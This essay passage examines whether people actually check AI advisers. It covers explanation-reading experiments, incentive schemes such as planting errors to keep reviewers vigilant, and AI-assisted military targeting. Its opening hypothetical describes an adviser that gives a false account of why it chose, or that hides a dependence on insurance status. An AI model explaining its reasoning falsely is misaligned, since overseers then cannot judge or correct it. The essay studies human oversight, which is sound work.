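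Suppose the adviser writes that it nearly chose the monitored ward because an asthma drug might have raised the patient's lactate, but the drug actually had no influence on its calculations. The doctor can still repeat the test and choose the ward if the new reading is normal. Her override would be productive even though the explanation was false.

She cannot use the same sentence to judge the adviser. It gives her no reason to think that the adviser allows for asthma drugs, so she still has to watch for the problem in the next patient who takes one. If the advice actually depended on the patient's insurance, a sound argument about lactate would draw her attention away from that. She also couldn't give the argument to the patient's family or an auditor as the reason for the recommendation. To find out whether the drug would have changed the advice, she has to enter the corrected lactate and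 run the adviser again.

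## Do people use the alternatives when time and incentives work against them?

Entering a corrected lactate value and running the AI adviser again takes a minute or two. A doctor will do it only if she has read the explanation and found a reason to question it, and experiments suggest that people often do not read explanations closely enough to find one.

### Five seconds on the explanation

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), Spillner, Ringe and colleagues at the University of Bremen set out to compare ways of presenting explanations. Their 283 online participants predicted whether each of 15 university students would graduate or drop out, first alone and then after seeing an AI's prediction, which was right for 11 of the 15. One group saw only the prediction. The other groups also saw how much each fact about the student had counted towards the prediction, shown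 as coloured highlighting, a bar chart or written text.

Participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation in 44.8% of cases. The researchers also hid an instruction in one explanation to choose the plainly wrong answer. Of the people who saw it, all of whom had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% did not follow it.

Participants who gave their final answer within two seconds were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% for those who took more than 20 seconds. This is evidence against Spillner and colleagues' initial suspicion that participants weren't trying. The hidden instruction also came with the easiest case, in which the AI agreed with everyone's first answer, and participants generally spent about half as long on advice that agreed with them. That is a sensible way to save time, but when a doctor and the AI make the same mistake, she is least likely to read the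 counterfactual that could have exposed it.

When the AI disagreed with them, participants changed their answer 48% of the time if the AI was right and 34% of the time if it was wrong. In the terms used for Asha and Ben, they rejected 52% of the right advice and 66% of the wrong advice, for a d′ of only about 0.36. They changed their answers most often with the text and the bar chart, which they also looked at longest. Participants with no experience of AI who read the text gave up 73.3% of their correct answers when the AI was wrong and 76.7% of their incorrect answers when it was right. These subgroup comparisons are exploratory, but they suggest that getting people to read an explanation is not enough to help them tell right advice from wrong.

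### The same doses with or without reasons

Experts with a patient in front of them might read more carefully. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) gave 86 intensive-care doctors 16 written sepsis cases each and asked for doses of fluid and vasopressor. The AI's advice came from the AI Clinician, the model that Sivaraman and colleagues later retrained. Depending on the case, doctors saw no advice, the doses that other doctors had chosen, the AI's doses, or the AI's doses with a simple account of which patient features had mattered most.

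| What the doctor saw | Shift in fluid (ml per hour) | Shift in vasopressor (µg per kg per minute) | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | – | 83 seconds |
| Other doctors' doses | 70 (not significant) | 0.04 (not significant) | 83 seconds |
| AI's doses | 90 | 0.05 | 79 seconds |
| AI's doses and explanation | 85 | 0.05 | 83 seconds |

The AI's advice changed the doses doctors prescribed, and the explanation did not increase its influence. The shifts are differences in either direction from the average dose without advice, so they do not show how far doctors moved towards the AI's recommended dose or whether the new doses were better.

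Doctors spent no longer on a case when it came with an explanation. They may have read the explanation quickly or skipped it. The experiment recorded only final doses and questionnaire answers, so it can't distinguish between the two. Some doctors did read the explanations, since they complained that the features named made no physiological sense.

Trainees rated the usefulness of the explanations at 2.22 out of 5 on average, and senior doctors rated it at 1.97. These ratings were unrelated to how closely a doctor had followed the explained advice. A hospital that surveyed its staff about an explanation would therefore learn little about its effect on prescriptions. Both groups gave higher ratings, 2.98 and 2.39, to the idea of seeing other doctors' doses beside the AI's, although no condition in the experiment showed both.

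Both experiments used lists of feature weights, which do not show what would have changed the advice, so neither isolates the effect of counterfactual displays. A single sentence about lactate takes less time to read than a chart, so people may skip it less often, but this has not been tested.

### Why a more accurate adviser gets less checking

Suppose the doctor does read the sentence about lactate. Following it up by repeating the test still takes effort, and the effort pays off only if the advice is wrong:

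gain from checking = (chance the advice is wrong × chance of catching the error × cost of the error) − effort

In an invented example, checking the AI's advice catches 60% of errors and takes the doctor £5 worth of effort. A missed error costs the hospital £10,000 but costs the doctor only £100 in extra work and complaints.

| Adviser is wrong in | Doctor's gain from each check | Hospital's gain from each check |
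|---|---|---|
| 20 of 100 cases | £7.00 | £1,195 |
| 5 of 100 cases | −£2.00 | £295 |
| 1 of 100 cases | −£4.40 | £55 |

The hospital wants her to check in every row. She gains by it only while the adviser is wrong more than about 8% of the time. A counterfactual that halved the effort would lower that point to about 4%, so it would keep her checking an adviser that errs in 5 of 100 cases but not one that errs in 1 of 100. (Most doctors care about a patient's life for its own sake, which moves them towards the hospital's column. The sums apply better to someone reviewing insurance claims.)

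Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School describe a "human-AI contracting paradox". According to Knowledge at Wharton's summary of their argument, the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as AI errors become rare. An organisation may then rationally let the AI work alone and accept occasional failures, or even prefer a less reliable AI that keeps its staff engaged.

Yin, Su and Li (2026) make the argument mathematically in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. They model a worker who can submit the AI's answer unchanged or make an effort to find its mistakes. In the simplest form of the model, effort is a number from 0 to 1 that equals the worker's chance of catching an error, and its cost is half its square. If each correct answer earns a reward R and the AI is wrong with probability p, the worker does best with an effort of R × p. To keep effort at 0.5, the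 employer must pay 2.5 units per correct answer when the AI is wrong 20% of the time, and 50 units when it is wrong 1% of the time. Yin and colleagues prove that under any payment rule based only on accuracy, the payment needed to maintain effort grows without limit as errors disappear, though it may grow more slowly under some rules.

They propose that the employer replace the AI's answer with a wrong one in a small, random share of tasks and pay a bonus for each planted error the worker corrects. The worker's best level of effort then depends on the share of planted errors and the size of the bonus, rather than on how often the AI fails by itself. With errors planted in 5% of tasks and a bonus of 10 units, effort stays at 0.5 however good the AI becomes.

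Yin and colleagues had data labelling in mind. A hospital could hardly show a doctor false advice about a real patient unless someone was ready to intercept it, though it could add old scans with known AI mistakes to a radiologist's queue. The model also assumes that workers know how often the AI errs. But *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) attributes the problem in its title partly to workers misjudging what the AI can do.

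There is some evidence that people save effort in this way. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people put in less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. The best policy in their analysis lets the AI decide the cases it is confident about and sends the uncertain ones to people, along with its prediction. This spares people the dullest checking, but they can no longer override the AI when it is confident, including when it is wrong.

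### Paying people to decide for themselves

A more direct approach is to change what people earn. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, start from the rule that a purely self-interested person would use. She accepts the AI's answer whenever

P(AI right) ≥ P(she is right) − effort ÷ stakes

where the stakes are the difference in value to her between a right answer and a wrong one. If a right answer is worth 6p more and working it out takes effort worth 1p, she should accept an AI up to 17 percentage points less accurate than she is. Over-reliance can therefore be the strategic choice that Vasconcelos and colleagues describe, even for someone who knows exactly how good the AI is.

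To test a remedy, Holstein and colleagues gave 180 people five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs. For each one, participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then either accepted the answer or solved the task themselves. A third of them earned 6p for every right answer. Another third earned 3p, plus a 3p bonus if they had solved the task themselves. The rest earned 3p, plus a 6p bonus if they had solved the task themselves and the AI's confidence was low.

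| | No bonus | Bonus on every photograph | Bonus only where the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer without trying | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| The same, where people usually beat the AI | 22.1% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| The same, where the AI usually beat people | 73.4% | 29.7% | 52.3% |
| Right answers, all photographs | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Right answers, where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |

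The first row measures all reliance on the AI. The second row is closer to a measure of over-reliance, because accepting the AI's answer there was usually a mistake. In that row, the bonuses reduced reliance by at most nine percentage points. Much of the overall fall in reliance came on photographs that the AI was better at classifying.

The targeted bonus did better than the general one. On the photographs where people had the advantage, accuracy was about seven points higher with the targeted bonus than with no bonus. The paper reports all these differences in accuracy as statistically significant, using a method that gives some participants more weight than others. In an ordinary comparison between groups of 60, none of them would be large enough to rule out chance, although the fall in overall reliance easily would be.

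Some participants gamed the bonus by choosing to solve a task they would willingly have left to the AI, then entering the AI's answer. With a bonus on every photograph, 45.4% of answers followed this pattern, compared with 17.3% without one. These figures probably overstate the gaming, since someone who works out the right answer will often match the AI, but several participants described doing it. A doctor who did the same would appear in a hospital's records to be working independently of the AI.

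Participants offered the targeted bonus found the work more demanding and finished fewer photographs. The bonus also depends on the AI being unsure when it is wrong, because a confident error carries no bonus. Participants never saw a second answer or a counterfactual, so the experiment can't show whether paying people to think would make them use one.

### What is known about military targeting

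In war, operators may face many recommendations and little time, and their errors mostly harm other people. The best-known allegations concern Lavender, one of the targeting systems that Kozlovski classes as decision support. In April 2024, unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told reporters that it had scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100, and that as many as 37,000 people were on its list at one point. According to Fortune (2024), the officers said they knew the system was only 90% accurate but spent only seconds on each person, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. One version gave the time as 20 seconds. Fortune could not verify their account.

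Israel's military (IDF, 2024) denies that the software selects targets or that its use breaks international law. In a statement last updated in October 2026, it describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and says analysts may not identify a target from it alone. Under the rules it describes, an analyst must assess the intelligence, an authorised officer must approve the target, and a commander decides whether to strike. For Habsora, a related system that suggests buildings and other objects as targets, the analyst must independently examine the basis of each suggestion.

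The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the statement sets out the rules and the officers described what people did. An army can require an independent examination and still have analysts who spend 20 seconds on it. The IDF gives no review times that would confirm or contradict the officers' account.

For the United States, there is better public information on the pace of AI-assisted targeting than on how people reviewed the targets. After the strikes on Iran that began in February 2026, the head of US Central Command confirmed that its forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools". Just Security also reports a sworn Pentagon declaration that the Maven Smart System, the military's main AI targeting platform, had helped direct over 2,000 munitions at 2,000 targets within 96 hours. According to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026),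 Central Command used Anthropic's language model Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

That is one target every 86 seconds, but the figure doesn't show how long each review took, because many people can work in parallel and someone may have examined a fixed site years earlier. How closely anyone looked at each target is not public. The Pentagon and Palantir, which makes Maven, declined to comment to Al-Monitor (2026) on how the system had performed. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) notes that even the number of earlier US strikes in which Maven's algorithms played a part remains classified.

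A review based on outdated information can be worse than a hurried one. One of the first strikes on Iran hit a school in the city of Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. The Decoder, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, reports that an intelligence analyst had flagged changes at the site in 2019, but that the note went unseen and the relevant systems did not communicate with each other. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people. Without a comparison of old and new satellite images, reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target.

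If those accounts are right, explaining the recommendation would probably not have saved the school. The adviser apparently did not have the fact that mattered, so no counterfactual could have mentioned it. An opposing argument might have helped, but only if whoever or whatever wrote it had access to the analyst's note or newer images. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to guarantee control. A second option on the screen would not solve that problem by itself.

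It is also unclear whether the people approving these targets saw any alternatives. A prioritised list ranks targets to help a commander choose what to strike next, but it gives no reason to leave a particular building alone. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) include generating and challenging courses of action among the uses that governments and companies have proposed for military AI, but say they lack exact information about how the systems work internally. In *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) likewise warn that people without privileged access can seldom establish what part such a system played in a particular use of force.

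### What a log would have to record

Civilian records leave a similar gap. The audit of VioGén, the Spanish police system, counted how often officers followed its recommendations, but not what else they considered. Lane and colleagues' field experiment recorded real screening decisions, but the rationales explained only the AI's recommendation. The NASA researchers tracked which other airports pilots looked into, but only in a simulation. None of these studies measures both overrides and the use of displayed alternatives in a deployed adviser. Hospitals, airlines or public agencies may well hold such records, and someone may have published them.

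A useful log would need at least four entries for each decision.

| Entry | In the hospital | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's first judgement, before any advice | "Monitored ward" | The display gets credit for a choice she had already made |
| The alternatives shown, and which she opened | Opened the lactate counterfactual for 12 seconds | Nobody can separate a useless alternative from an unread one |
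| The final choice, in full | Monitored ward, with a repeat lactate test in two hours | A partly accepted recommendation looks like a plain yes or no |
| The outcome | No transfer to intensive care within two days | The hospital can count overrides but not productive ones |

Each entry has a weakness. Asking for a first judgement takes time and may make people less willing to change it, since the Bremen participants who spent longer on their first answer were less likely to change it. A hospital could ask for first judgements in only a random sample of cases. A record that someone opened the panel does not prove that they read it, as five-second visits suggest. The outcome for a patient on the ward does not show what would have happened in intensive care, so senior doctors would have to review some cases without knowing what the adviser had recommended.

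Holstein and colleagues point out that individual decisions in medical diagnosis, legal review and content moderation already tend to be logged, and that their outcomes become known over time. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that armed forces document AI flaws and user mistakes the way they already report accidents. Accident reports would include a strike on a school but not the wrong recommendations that an officer rejected, and without those nobody can work out how often operators catch errors.

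Even with a perfect log, wrong recommendations take longer to collect when the adviser rarely errs. Detecting a rise from 40% to 50% in the rejection of wrong advice requires 385 wrong recommendations per display. Collecting that many would take about 1,900 decisions if the adviser errs in 20 of 100 cases, and 38,500 if it errs in 1 of 100. Planting old cases with known errors, as Yin and colleagues suggest, would shorten the wait considerably.

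The log could also change the behaviour it records. Like the Polish job-centre managers who feared scrutiny, a doctor who knows her superiors will see every departure from the advice may decide that agreeing is safer. The hospital would get more reliable data if the people who analyse the log had no say in her appraisal.
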